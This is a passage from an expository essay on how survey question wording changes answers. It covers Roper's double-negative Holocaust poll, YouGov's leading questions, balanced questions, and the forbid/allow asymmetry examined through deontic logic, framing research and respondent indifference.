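Real opinion is very unlikely to have changed, since the original wording still produced 33 percent in Gallup's survey two months before Roper's new wording produced 1.1 percent. Gallup also asked both halves of its sample a more specific question, and JTA's *Pollster Disavows Results of Ajcommittee Holocaust Survey* (1994) reports that fewer than 3 percent of respondents said the Holocaust definitely or probably did not happen. If the halves were equal in size, and even if all of those respondents had heard Roper's original wording, they would be fewer than 6 percent of that half. At least four in five of the people who answered "possible" therefore did not think that the Holocaust probably never happened.

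Roper's new question kept the word "possible", and its alternative, "certain", is about as strong as "impossible". Someone who understood both questions should have given the same answer to each, even if they thought the claim possible but not probable. Most of the original 22 percent must therefore have misread the question.

Roper's question has only one grammatical reading, so it was not ambiguous in the usual sense, but it was so hard to follow that many people gave the opposite of the answer they intended. Because the fault was plainly in the question, the case does not fit neatly under unreliable respondents either. *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll*, in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts that Burns Roper, the firm's chairman, took the blame himself and admitted to fellow pollsters that his firm should have neither written nor approved the question.

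Roper's staff overlooked the double negative while concentrating on avoiding words that would encourage people to say yes. The results didn't alert them to the mistake because they seemed consistent with answers to the other 16 questions. When people in Britain, France and Germany were asked the same question, only 5 to 8 percent answered that it was possible the Holocaust never happened. David Harris, the American Jewish Committee's director, said this had given the wording more credence. But a believable figure is weak evidence that people understood a question, and translation may have made the double negative easier to follow in French and German.

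### Adding a reason, or asking people to agree

Some rewordings add an argument. The British pollster YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about whether the UK should leave the European Convention on Human Rights. One asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the UK should leave to "better control who comes in and out of the country". Another asked whether they agreed or disagreed that it should stay so that everyone could enjoy "strict legal protection of their fundamental human rights". The third asked only whether the UK should withdraw or stay.

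| Wording | Leave | Stay | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, to control the border | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| No reason given | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Stay, to protect rights | 21% | 61% | 18% |

YouGov stresses the 37-point swing in net support for leaving, from −3 to −40. The argument for staying raised support for staying by 13 points but hardly changed the share who wanted to leave, so the extra support probably came mostly from people who would otherwise have given neither answer (last column). The argument for leaving drew in undecided people and also reduced support for staying by 7 points.

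Each argument also changes what a person is agreeing to. Someone might want to leave for a different reason, or want to stay while accepting that leaving would help control the border. An answer of "agree" or "disagree" does not separate a person's view of the policy from their view of the reason given for it.

YouGov attributes these gaps to leading wording, but the experiment also changed the answer format. Both leading questions asked people to agree or disagree, while the neutral question offered a choice. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, could explain part of each gap.

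A second experiment gives some idea of how large that part might be. When YouGov asked people whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, 22 percent agreed. When it asked whether they agreed or disagreed, 24 percent agreed. When it offered the options "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", only 17 percent chose "too little". If acquiescence caused the 7-point difference between the last two figures and had the same effect on the question about the Convention, it would account for 7 of the 18 points by which the first argument raised support for leaving.

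That estimate is rough. YouGov says people had firmer views about Ukraine, so acquiescence may have been stronger in the first experiment. The last Ukraine question also added a middle option, which may have attracted people with mild views. A cleaner design would test four versions of the question about leaving, with and without the argument in both the agreement and the choice format. This would separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the format.

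### Spelling out both sides

Pollsters often have to decide how much of the opposing view to state. An *unbalanced* question mentions only one side, for example by asking whether there should be a law requiring people to turn down their heating in a fuel shortage. A *minimally balanced* question adds a few words, such as "or should not". A *fully balanced* question states both alternatives at length.

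In *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions*, Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues (2005) tested both types in national telephone polls that asked whether the US government was doing enough to protect citizens' rights during its war on terrorism. In June 2002, 67.4 percent said yes to the minimally balanced question and 66.5 percent to the fully balanced one. In December, near the end of a much longer interview, the figures were 64.2 and 63.6 percent.

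The two polls combined show a difference of about 0.7 points, with a standard error of 2.1. This is good evidence against a gap as large as Rugg's, but it does not rule out a difference of 4 or 5 points.

Two wordings could also produce equal percentages even if one made people answer more carelessly. Shaeffer and colleagues checked for this by comparing answers with those to related questions that everyone heard in the same form, such as whether the country should do more to prevent attacks. Careless answers weaken the relation between the two. In the first poll, the relation was slightly stronger for the minimal version, but not reliably so. In the second, it was stronger for the full version on five of eight related questions and for the minimal version on three, about what one would expect from chance. Only one of the eight differences was significant. The researchers note that they tested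 only one question and cannot rule out a difference for others.

Liu and Cho (2016), in *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales*, tested 16 questions online, each in one fully balanced, one unbalanced and two minimally balanced versions. The answers differed significantly for only one question, where 83 percent said they followed the news regularly with the fully balanced wording, compared with 87 or 88 percent with the others. With 16 independent tests at the 5 percent level, there is a 56 percent chance of at least one significant difference even if wording never matters.

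Liu and Cho conclude that the formats are statistically indistinguishable, but there are signs of small effects. If the wording made no difference, a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce differences at least as large) should be above 0.5 about as often as below it, but 13 of the 16 in these experiments were below. The questions are not independent, because the same people answered several of them. Liu and Cho's combined tests allow for this, and they also came close to significance in both experiments (p = 0.06 and 0.07). Balancing seems to change the answers to some of these questions, by a few points at most.

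One of the 16 questions, on the respondent's gender, shows how much of this could be luck. Wording can hardly affect the answer, yet the share of men ranged from 33 to 39 percent across the four groups of about 500.

Leaving out one side altogether can change the answers. In Schuman and Presser's experiment on heating, 38.3 percent supported the law when the question was unbalanced, but 29.4 percent did when it added "or do you oppose such a law". A 1996 analysis that combined a series of experiments also found that unbalanced questions drew more support for the side they mentioned. Liu and Cho plausibly suggest that their own result differed because their respondents could see both answers on the screen, whereas people on the telephone may hear only the side that the question mentions.

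### Using known cases to check a test

Researchers can use these cases as controls when testing any method meant to detect when a rewording matters. The method should find a clear difference for a *known-change* pair, such as "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", but not for a *known-null* pair, such as "space exploration" with and without "program". If it misses the first difference or keeps finding effects in the second pair, something is wrong with it.

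The welfare pair is an easy test. With only about 15 people per wording, a researcher would detect a gap as large as the one in 1985 about four times in five. When opinion is nearly evenly divided, detecting a 5-point gap that often takes almost 1,600 people per wording. A method that succeeds on "welfare" may therefore be useless for subtler changes, so researchers should also test it on some General Social Survey pairs with moderate gaps, such as those on crime and drugs.

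Judging a method also takes many null pairs, because even a sound method will sometimes raise a false alarm. At the usual 5 percent level, it should raise one for about one null pair in 20. A sound method would raise four or more in 20 independent pairs less than 2 percent of the time, so that many would be a good reason to distrust the method.

The experiments on unbalanced questions suggest that a pair of wordings that is harmless in one setting may not be harmless in another, so anyone testing a language model would need to check the control pairs again. The size of a gap also doesn't show its cause. Roper's double negative and the word "welfare" both moved answers by more than 20 points, but the double negative made people misread the question, while "welfare" gave them something different to judge. A method meant to distinguish these causes should be tested on both examples.

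## Does "not allow" mean the same as "forbid"?

Rugg's figures imply that at least 21 of every 100 people with an opinion would have refused both to allow speeches against democracy and to forbid them. These people contradict themselves only if "not allow" and "forbid" mean the same thing. If the verbs differ in meaning, all 21 may have answered sensibly, and the gap shows how many people hold a view between a ban and full permission.

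This argument has four versions. "Forbid" may sound harsher than "not allow". "Allow" may refer to an official grant of permission, so refusing it falls short of a ban. People may infer something about the topic from the pollster's choice of verb. Or the verb may change which arguments people consider. Evidence against one version may not count against the others, so it helps to keep them separate.

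### A harsher word

Schuman and Presser suggested that "forbid" sounds harsher and is therefore harder to endorse, while "allow" can sound like encouragement. Someone who mildly disliked the speeches might then be unwilling either to forbid or to allow them. These are differences in *connotation*, the associations a word has beyond what it refers to. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same spending habits, but many people would accept being called thrifty and object to being called stingy.

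*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three Polish experiments, the third of which measured these associations. In it, 329 people each rated either "forbid" or "allow" on scales from −5 to 5. On scales such as "obstacle" to "incentive", "forbid" averaged −3.24 and "allow" 2.52. On others, such as "penalty" to "reward", the averages were −2.65 and 1.75. "Forbid" was therefore somewhat further from neutral, as the tone explanation requires. But any pair of opposites would probably score on opposite sides of zero. A better test would compare "forbid" with "not allow", which nobody in the experiment rated.

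One result from the same experiment seems to count against the tone explanation, but it is weak evidence about the asymmetry. Before reading any arguments, supporters of genetically modified crops were about equally supportive whichever verb the question used, and opponents were equally opposed. The researchers concluded from such results that the asymmetry is elusive. However, they had sorted people into supporters and opponents by their answers to the same question. Rugg's gap is a difference in how many people end up on each side, and the averages within each side could match even if "forbid" had moved many people from one side to the other.

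Even if "forbid" sounds harsher, whether the two questions are equivalent depends on what policy people picture when they hear each one. Someone who thinks of arrests when they hear "forbid" and a refused permit when they hear "not allow" is judging two different policies. If they picture the same policy for both wordings and just dislike the word "forbid", they are answering the same question, and the gap in responses is closer to a response artifact.

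### Saying no to both without contradiction

Two statements are *contradictories* if exactly one of them must be true, like "the soup is hot" and "the soup is not hot". They are *contraries* if they cannot both be true but can both be false, like "the soup is hot" and "the soup is cold", which are both false if the soup is lukewarm. Rugg's respondents look inconsistent if "allow" and "forbid" are contradictories, but not if they are contraries.

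Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, traditionally treats "allowed" and "forbidden" as contradictories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out a scheme in which an act is impermissible exactly when it is not permissible. "Obligatory" and "impermissible" are contraries, because no act can be both and an optional act is neither.

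The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of modern deontic logic, at first accepted that permission is just the absence of a prohibition, but he rejected this view in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. He argues that nobody can list every possible act, because people keep inventing new ones. His example is that nobody could get drunk before people learned to distil alcohol, although beer and wine are older than distilling. Lawmakers therefore always leave many acts without any rule, and these acts are neither forbidden nor permitted.

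Von Wright calls an act *weakly permitted* if it is not forbidden. It is *strongly permitted* if the lawmaker's rules also cover it, which roughly means that the lawmaker has considered the act and decided to permit it. *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* gives the example of a child whom nobody has forbidden to smoke, but who cannot plausibly claim to have permission.

The two senses of "permitted" lead to different answers:

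| What the person wants for the speeches | "Forbid" them? | "Allow" them, in the weak sense? | "Allow" them, in the strong sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban | Yes | No | No |
| No rule either way | No | Yes | No |
| Express permission | No | Yes | Yes |

If everyone took "allow" in the strong sense, people in the first two rows would say no to "allow", but only those in the first row would say yes to "forbid". The gap would be the share of people in the middle row, about 21 percent of Rugg's respondents with an opinion. They would want the government to leave the speeches alone without approving of them.

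Ordinary use of the verbs gives this reading some support. In her book *The forbid/allow asymmetry*, Holleman analyses "forbid" as always putting up a barrier, whereas "allow" can mean either removing a barrier or not putting one up. Removing a barrier resembles strong permission, and not putting one up resembles weak permission.

Permission can also include more than not being stopped. Von Wright says that permission gives a person a *right* if others are also forbidden to prevent the act, and a *claim* if someone is also ordered to make the act possible. A city might simply let a speaker talk, or it might also stop opponents from breaking up the meeting or provide a hall. If respondents take "allow" to include this protection or help, they can say the city should not allow the speech without wanting it banned.

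Logicians still debate whether strong permission is a separate kind of rule, as *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) discusses. Von Wright thought it might amount to a promise by the lawmaker not to interfere. The debate matters little for the survey answers, because even a promise not to interfere is more than the absence of a ban.

A person could also answer no to both questions because of the word "should". Even if "allow" just means "not forbid", "the government should forbid the speeches" means that it is obliged to forbid them, and "the government should allow the speeches" means that it is obliged not to forbid them. Someone who thinks the government is free to decide either way can reject both. But in everyday English, "I don't think they should allow it" usually means "I think they should not allow it", so probably few people had this in mind.

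A more serious objection is that a legal system can include a general rule permitting everything it does not forbid. Von Wright points out that such a rule leaves no act unregulated, so it would empty the middle row of the table and make "forbidden" and "permitted" contradictories again. Many people probably think of a free country in roughly this way, especially where speech is concerned, and it is hard to believe that a fifth of Rugg's respondents had a considered preference for a law that neither forbade nor permitted the speeches. But they would have needed only a feeling that "allow" means a little more than leaving people alone.

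### What the choice of verb gives away

A listener can learn different things from two descriptions of the same facts. The descriptions are *logically equivalent* if each must be true whenever the other is. Sher and McKenzie (2006) call them *information equivalent* if the listener can infer nothing relevant to a decision from the speaker's choice between them. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent but not information equivalent. McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found in 2003 that people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full to begin with.

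Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes a dice experiment in which people tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they would have expected. Each person got a die with either one black side and five white sides, or five black sides and one white. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that the results would vary. After six rolls, each person described the outcome in terms of either black or white. When each colour had come up three times, 83 percent of those whose die had one black side described the outcome in terms of black, compared with 36 percent of those whose die had five.

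Now imagine a listener who knows about this habit but has not seen the die, and thinks that either kind is equally likely. The speaker says that black came up three times out of six. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the die has only one black side is

P(one black side | "black") = (0.83 × 0.5) / (0.83 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.5) = 0.70

If the speaker had said "white" instead, the probability would be (0.17 × 0.5) / (0.17 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.5) = 0.21. Because every roll is either black or white, the two reports are logically equivalent, but a sensible listener would draw opposite conclusions about the die from them.

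Listeners seem to pick up on such habits. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one. The researchers asked them to pour water from one to the other, then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that the participants had not guessed the purpose of the task.

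"Forbid" and "allow" could work in the same way. People usually propose to forbid things that are legal and to allow things that are not. A respondent who knows little about the law might therefore take "Should the government allow this?" as a hint that it is illegal, perhaps for good reason, and "Should the government forbid this?" as a hint that it is normal. Both inferences would push answers toward Rugg's gap.

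The opposite inference is also possible, since a pollster may ask about forbidding something because many people consider it dangerous. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to measure how speakers use the verbs. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, set a suitable standard, which is that the circumstances that lead speakers to choose a description must also justify listeners' reactions to it. The experiments on dice and cups support that kind of explanation for descriptions of proportions, but they do not test it for bans.

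A split ballot assigns the verb at random, so the choice of verb contains no information about the topic. Respondents don't know this and may treat the question as they would in ordinary conversation. One way to test this is to tell some of them that a computer chose the verb at random. If the gap between the two wordings comes from people reading something into the verb, it should shrink in that group. Leong (2018) found a similar change when speakers and listeners had competing interests. Speakers stopped choosing descriptions according to the starting point, and listeners stopped drawing conclusions from them.

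How much this matters depends on what one wants to conclude from inconsistent answers. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) argue that if two descriptions are truly equivalent and people judge them differently, at least one judgment must be wrong. They combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described the same outcome in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. In studies that compared separate groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. Their argument is valid, but they counted descriptions as equivalent if the expected outcomes were the same. Such descriptions can still convey different information, so the average effect may partly reflect reasonable inferences as well as errors.

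People often defend their inconsistent answers. McKenzie and colleagues asked people how lean some ground beef was, first describing it as "85% lean" and then as "15% fat", or the reverse. Forty-five percent gave different ratings. The researchers then showed everyone both descriptions together and explained that only the wording differed, but just 15 percent changed their ratings. Those who had answered inconsistently rated the reasonableness of doing so at 6.4 on an 11-point scale, slightly above the midpoint of 6. They may have invented a justification afterwards, so this doesn't prove that an inference caused their answers, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who answers inconsistently has made a mistake.

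### Weighing different arguments

Rugg suggested that "forbid" draws attention to civil liberties. This could change people's answers even if they understand the question and infer nothing about the pollster. They may value both free speech and the protection of democracy without having decided how to rank them, and answer according to the value the wording brings to mind. McKenzie and colleagues argue that there may then be no single best answer, so giving different answers to two descriptions need not be an error.

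The Polish experiments, with 655 participants in total, tested whether "forbid" and "allow" change how people respond to arguments. In the first, 151 people who supported barbecues in public parks read a message against them. All attitude scales ran from −5 to 5, and the researchers reversed the answers about forbidding so that higher scores always meant more support for the activity. Average support fell from 3.31 to 1.78 among people asked about forbidding barbecues, but only from 3.54 to 2.92 among those asked about allowing them. The verb did not affect how strong people thought the arguments were.

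The second experiment had 175 participants, who read balanced arguments about genetically modified crops or euthanasia and listed the thoughts that came to mind. The researchers calculated what share of each person's relevant thoughts was positive or negative:

| Group | Verb | Positive thoughts | Negative thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Allow | 37% | 8% |
| Supporters | Forbid | 12% | 42% |
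| Opponents | Allow | 7% | 45% |
| Opponents | Forbid | 10% | 29% |

With "allow", both supporters and opponents had more thoughts for their existing view than against it. With "forbid", opponents' thoughts were less one-sided, and supporters had more negative thoughts than positive ones.

In the third experiment, people rated arguments about genetically modified crops. When the wording was "allow", they found arguments for their own side 1.62 points more persuasive than those for the other side, compared with 0.99 points for "forbid". Afterwards, opponents moved 2.2 points towards supporting the crops with "forbid" and 1.0 with "allow". Supporters moved in the opposite direction, by 1.6 points with "forbid" and 0.7 with "allow". The researchers think "forbid" makes people cautious, so they rely less on what they already believe.

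Another possible explanation is that some respondents misread the scale. When the question is about forbidding genetically modified crops, people who oppose the crops should answer that they are in favour. Someone who answered "strongly against", meaning against the crops, would be counted as a supporter of them. Their thoughts would then appear surprisingly balanced or even hostile to the crops, and if they used the scale correctly the second time, they would seem to have changed their mind. Such mistakes could produce most of the pattern that the researchers attribute to open-mindedness.

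The second experiment contains a hint that this happened. The researchers excluded 11 people whose attitudes had apparently moved from one end of the scale to the other. Including them considerably strengthened the difference between the verbs (the F statistic for attitude change rose from 5.1 to 15.6), which suggests that most of the 11 had been asked about forbidding.

In the third experiment, about one in five people in the "forbid" group would have had to misuse the scale to account for all of the extra attitude change. The same proportion would explain the reduced bias in how persuasive people found the arguments, but it would take about two in five to explain the result for which side people thought the arguments supported. These proportions are large, so misuse of the scale is unlikely to explain the results fully, but it could easily have inflated them.

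Even taken at face value, the experiments do not explain Rugg's gap very well. They suggest that "forbid" makes both supporters and opponents more open to the other side. If most people start out opposed, as in Rugg's survey, more people should move towards permission than away from it, which would produce a gap like Rugg's. But if most people start out in favour, the gap should reverse. In 1989, most Americans would have allowed interracial marriage, and the gap still went in the usual direction. Poll respondents also don't normally read arguments before they answer, so the effect might not arise in a poll.

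### Gaps with other words, and topics without a gap

Similar effects with other pairs of words are hard to explain in terms of permission. When Kamoen and colleagues asked people to rate texts, some texts got better ratings if the question used "impersonal" instead of "personal", although neither word concerns permission. The logical explanation could still hold if the words are contraries, so that a text of middling warmth is neither personal nor impersonal. A reader who disagrees with both descriptions will then seem to like the text more when the question uses the negative one. But a text can also easily be neither "fascinating" nor "boring", and that pair showed no reliable difference in ratings.

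These ratings are an even bigger problem for the information explanation. If asking whether a text is impersonal suggests that it is, the negative word should have lowered the ratings, but it raised them. The best reply is that a question contains no claim, unlike a label on beef that reads "15 percent fat". This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the analogy between survey questions and framing experiments.

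Plain "not" should be a cleaner test of tone, since "cannot" contains no harsh verb. On the Utrecht voting website, the gap was 0.02 points for such negatives and 0.05 for words like "ban". The tone explanation predicts the larger effect for "ban", but the two sets of statements covered different issues, and both gaps are tiny. The small effect with "not" suggests that something besides tone also affects answers, though by far less than Rugg's 21 points.

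A reversed gap, such as the one Bishop and colleagues reported in 1988, is the strongest evidence against reading "allow" as "grant permission". Anyone who wants to grant permission for something must also reject a ban on it. If people answer consistently, the share who say no to "allow" must therefore be at least as large as the share who say yes to "forbid". A real reversal would mean that some people would say yes to both questions. To explain this, defenders of the reading would have to add a second cause, such as acquiescence (a tendency to say yes), or suppose that these people wanted to allow the activity in some places and forbid it in others.

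The 1989 question about an "admitted communist" showed no gap between the two wordings, while the question about interracial marriage showed a gap of 13 points. The tone explanation accounts for this contrast least well, because "forbid" presumably sounded just as harsh in both questions. The grant reading explains it slightly better. Couples need a licence to marry, so "allow" may sound more like an official grant there than it does for a speech. But Rugg's question was also about speeches, and it did show a gap. Familiarity with the law does not explain the contrast either, because interracial marriage had been legal throughout the United States since 1967.

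*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) argues that people translate similar attitudes into different answers. On this explanation, "forbid" can still sound harsher, but the verbs don't lead people to form different opinions. A difference in tone can also be consistent with the missing gap if a harsh word sways only people who are close to undecided, because most Americans may have made up their minds about letting communists speak by 1989. To test this, researchers need to measure how firmly people hold their opinions, separately from how they answer the two questions.

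## Do people without firm opinions cause the gap?

Rugg's gap may come from people who did not care about his question, as Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986). An indifferent person has no wish for the government either to forbid speeches against democracy or to allow them, so they say no to both questions. People with a definite view give opposite answers to the two questions, as the pollster expects.

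If this is right, we can work out from Rugg's percentages how many people of each kind he had. Only people who want a ban say yes to "forbid", so they make up 54 percent. Only people who want permission say yes to "allow", so they make up 100 − 75 = 25 percent. The other 21 percent are indifferent.

| View | Share | "Forbid" the speeches? | "Allow" the speeches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a ban | 54% | Yes | No |
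| Indifferent | 21% | No | No |
| Wants permission | 25% | No | Yes |

The arithmetic is the same if the middle group holds the definite opinion that the government should make no rule about the speeches. It also proves very little, because the three shares add up to 100 percent for any gap in the usual direction. To test the explanation, researchers have to find the indifferent people and check whether the gap comes from them.

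Rugg's 21 percent also can't be the people who told him they had no opinion, because these figures exclude them. The explanation requires another group, about 16 percent of everyone he asked, who were indifferent but answered anyway. This is plausible, because many people evidently give an opinion only when "don't know" isn't offered as an answer. Smith (1981) reports in *Nonattitudes* that when Schuman and Presser did offer it, the share choosing it typically rose by 20 to 25 points.

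### Finding the indifferent people

One summary of Hippler and Schwarz's *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* describes four experiments with a total of 1,008 German adults. Another describes a mail survey of 720 randomly chosen adults in an industrial city, with a response rate of 87 percent. The 1,008 probably include the mail survey's respondents. According to both summaries, the data supported the explanation.

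In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) report that the forbid/allow asymmetry on a question about using salt to melt snow on the streets occurred mainly among people who said they were indifferent. Waterplas, Billiet and Loosveldt (1988), in *The Forbid-Not Allow Asymmetry*, repeated the research with about 300 housewives in Flanders and also concluded that indifferent people were responsible for the asymmetry.

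This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but road salt is a favourable topic for it because few people have strong feelings about salt, whereas free speech is a matter of principle for many. Krosnick and Schuman also warn that the salt result may come from a flaw in the method, which Hippler and Schwarz had themselves pointed out. In any test of this kind, if people say how much they care *after* answering the main question, its wording may influence who claims to be indifferent. The indifferent people in the two halves of the sample would then no longer be comparable.

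Hippler and Schwarz also worked on a study that their explanation does not fit. In *A comparison of response effects in self-administered and telephone surveys*, Bishop, Hippler and colleagues (1987) asked students in Cincinnati and Mannheim, some by telephone and others on paper, whether smoking in public places such as restaurants should be allowed, or whether it should be forbidden. This study, published as a book chapter in 1988, is the one with the reversed gap.

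| Students | Would not allow | Would forbid | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, telephone | 48.9% | 52.4% | −3.5 |
| US, paper | 47.0% | 61.3% | −14.3 |
| Germany, telephone | 33.3% | 27.6% | 5.7 |
| Germany, paper | 52.9% | 32.6% | 20.3 |

Chance could easily explain the two telephone gaps, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between the two gaps on paper questionnaires, which is almost 35 points, or nearly four standard errors. The German students' results fit Hippler and Schwarz's explanation if 20 percent of the students were indifferent. For the American students, the same arithmetic gives −14 percent, which is impossible. Bishop and colleagues found these results hard to explain and asked for another replication.

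### Do strong opinions resist wording?

The indifference explanation is part of a broader belief that wording sways weak opinions but not strong ones. Cantril and Gallup both held this belief in the 1940s, and Payne wrote in 1951 that if people feel strongly, "their replies should come out about the same". Krosnick and Schuman found only three studies that had tested it, and their results were mixed.

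There are good reasons to expect people without firm opinions to cause the gap. Strong opinions tend to be more extreme, so a slightly harsher verb should not change someone's answer from yes to no or from no to yes. They also come to mind more easily, which makes people less likely to take an answer from the question's wording. People with strong opinions are also harder to persuade, so an argument inside a question should have less effect on them.

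Krosnick and Schuman tested the belief with 27 split-ballot experiments in American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. After the main question, each survey asked how strongly people felt (*intensity*), how much the issue affected their vote (*importance*) or how sure they were of their view (*certainty*). The researchers compared the wording effect between people with stronger and weaker opinions.

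Two of the experiments used Rugg's question. In December 1983, people said whether they were very certain about allowing speeches against democracy or found the issue difficult to decide. Among the very certain, 31.3 percent would not allow the speeches and 14.3 percent would forbid them, a gap of 17 points. Among those who found the issue difficult, the figures were 43.1 and 24.5 percent, a gap of about 19 points.

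These samples are too small to show that the two gaps are equal. The difference between them has a standard error of about 8 points, so the gap could be about 17 points larger among uncertain people than among very certain people, or 14 points smaller. But the gap among very certain people is more than three standard errors from zero, which is harder to reconcile with Hippler and Schwarz. Their arithmetic implies that 17 percent of these people were indifferent, although all of them had just said they were very certain.

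The two sets of results do not quite contradict each other, because a person can be very certain that the government should stay out of the matter. Krosnick and Schuman accept that indifference may differ enough from low certainty and low intensity for both to be right. If so, "indifferent" has to include people who firmly want no policy at all, which is very different from not caring.

The April 1984 experiment contradicted the belief more strongly. People answered on a five-point scale and said how intense their feelings were. The gap was 21.7 points among people with more intense feelings and practically zero among the rest, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The scale may explain part of this, because if it had a neutral middle point, indifferent people could choose that instead of saying no, and their gap would disappear. But this doesn't explain why people with intense feelings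 still had a gap as large as Rugg's. Krosnick and Schuman are wary of the result because it differs so much from the one four months earlier.

The other experiments changed the order of the questions or answers, added a counterargument, replaced a choice between two statements with "agree or disagree", or offered a middle answer. The last column shows how much larger the effect was among people with weaker opinions. A negative number means the effect was larger among people with *stronger* opinions.

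| Change to the question | Experiments | Extra effect with weaker opinions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a middle answer | 3 | 17.2 |
| Order of the answers | 4 | 2.8 |
| Order of the questions | 5 | 2.8 |
| Adding a counterargument | 9 | −2.8 |
| "Agree or disagree" instead of a choice | 4 | −5.4 |
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | 2 | −10.0 |
| All experiments | 27 | −0.4 |

The overall figure of −0.4 has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the true average is probably between −4 and 3, whereas the wording effects averaged about 13 points. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that these three measures of strength do not, in general, predict whom wording affects. When Krosnick and Schuman combined the three kinds of experiment with negative figures, people with stronger opinions showed wording effects 4.5 points larger on average, a statistically significant difference.

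Only the effect of offering a middle answer fit the old belief, and Krosnick and Schuman treat it as a special case. In 1976, they asked whether penalties for using marijuana should be more or less strict. Offering "about the same as they are now" raised the share giving that answer from 7.7 to 17.2 percent among people who felt strongly, and from 14.9 to 38.1 percent among the others.

A single experiment could easily have led a researcher to the opposite conclusion. In August 1979, people were less willing to support legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children after hearing a question about a serious defect in the baby. The effect was significantly larger among people who found the abortion issue difficult (28 points) than among those who were very certain about it (10 points). Three repetitions of the experiment found no significant difference between the groups, and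 in one of them the effect was slightly larger among the very certain. Krosnick and Schuman attributed the first result to chance.

In the other experiment, on oil supplies, whether the order of the question affected less certain people more depends on how one measures the effect. The experiment changed which of two forecasts the interviewer read first. Among people who were very certain, the share expecting the oil to run out within about 15 years rose from 7.8 to 16.7 percent. Among the less certain, it rose from 28.7 to 47.0 percent. The second effect is twice as large in percentage points, but the order multiplied the odds by a similar factor in both groups, 2.4 and 2.2. Krosnick and Schuman's significance tests use log odds, so they found no difference. A pollster worried about misreporting percentages might reasonably conclude that there was one. The choice of measure does not affect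 their overall average, which they calculated in percentage points.

The researchers consider several reasons they might have missed a real relation. Their measures of strength were only moderately reliable, but that should make the relation weaker, not make its direction keep changing. The wording of the main question could have changed how strong people said their opinions were, but in 28 of 32 comparisons, reported strength did not differ significantly between the wordings. They also asked the same people different versions of the question about compulsory union membership a few months apart. Adding a counterargument had an effect of 8.5 points among those with intense feelings and 7.6 points among the others.

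Krosnick and Schuman conclude that wording effects probably do not work as they had assumed, and that each kind may affect different people. Research on education supports this. Schuman and Presser had expected less educated people to be more sensitive to wording, but found no consistent pattern across their experiments. A 1996 analysis by Sowmya Narayan and Krosnick found that education matters for some wording effects but not others. In Utrecht, the wording effect was largest among the least politically sophisticated users.

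A German survey found the reverse. In *"Erlauben" vs. "nicht erlauben" oder "verbieten"*, Reuband (2001) asked some people to choose between "allow" and "not allow" and others between "allow" and "forbid". The share in favour of allowing depended on which pair they heard, and the difference was largest among people with more education and a better understanding of the questions. Reuband suggests that earlier studies found something different because their questions stated only one side. If the most careful readers distinguish most sharply between "not allow" and "forbid", carelessness doesn't explain the gap well.

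### Opinions made up on the spot

Someone without an opinion may also invent one when an interviewer asks. George Bishop and colleagues showed this by asking people in the Cincinnati area about the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975. The question, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), was whether the act should be repealed. About a third of the sample took a side.

The political scientist Philip Converse had already argued that many answers to real questions are just as empty. He followed a group of Americans through surveys in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that individual answers changed a great deal while the overall percentages hardly moved. He concluded that many people had no real position and picked an answer at random each time. Critics including Christopher Achen replied that the fault lay mostly with the questions, not the people. When rewording a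 question changes the answers, researchers face the same choice between a bad question and an unreliable respondent.

Random answers would not produce a forbid/allow gap, however. Let I be the share of people without an opinion, and let q be the probability that such a person says no, whichever verb they hear. If F is the share of people who want a ban, then

Share saying no to "allow" = F + qI

Share saying yes to "forbid" = F + (1 − q)I

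Gap = (2q − 1)I

In Hippler and Schwarz's explanation, q = 1, so the gap equals I, the share of indifferent people. If these people are equally likely to say yes or no, q is 0.5 and the gap is zero, however many of them there are. If they say no 80 percent of the time, I must be 35 percent to produce Rugg's 21-point gap. If they say no only 60 percent of the time, even a sample of only indifferent people would give a gap of just 20 points. Lack of opinion therefore explains Rugg's result only if people without opinions have a strong tendency to say no.

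The formula also allows a reversed gap if people without an opinion say yes more often than no. This could explain the reversed gap among the American students who answered on paper. But it would be odd for undecided Americans to lean towards yes while undecided Germans leaned towards no on the same question.

Answers about fictitious laws suggest that people don't usually pick at random. Smith describes how people worked out a position on the Monetary Control Act, a real but very obscure bill that Schuman and Presser asked about. Many assumed from the name that it was meant to fight inflation, and reasonably supported it because they wanted lower inflation, but the bill was actually about regulating banks.

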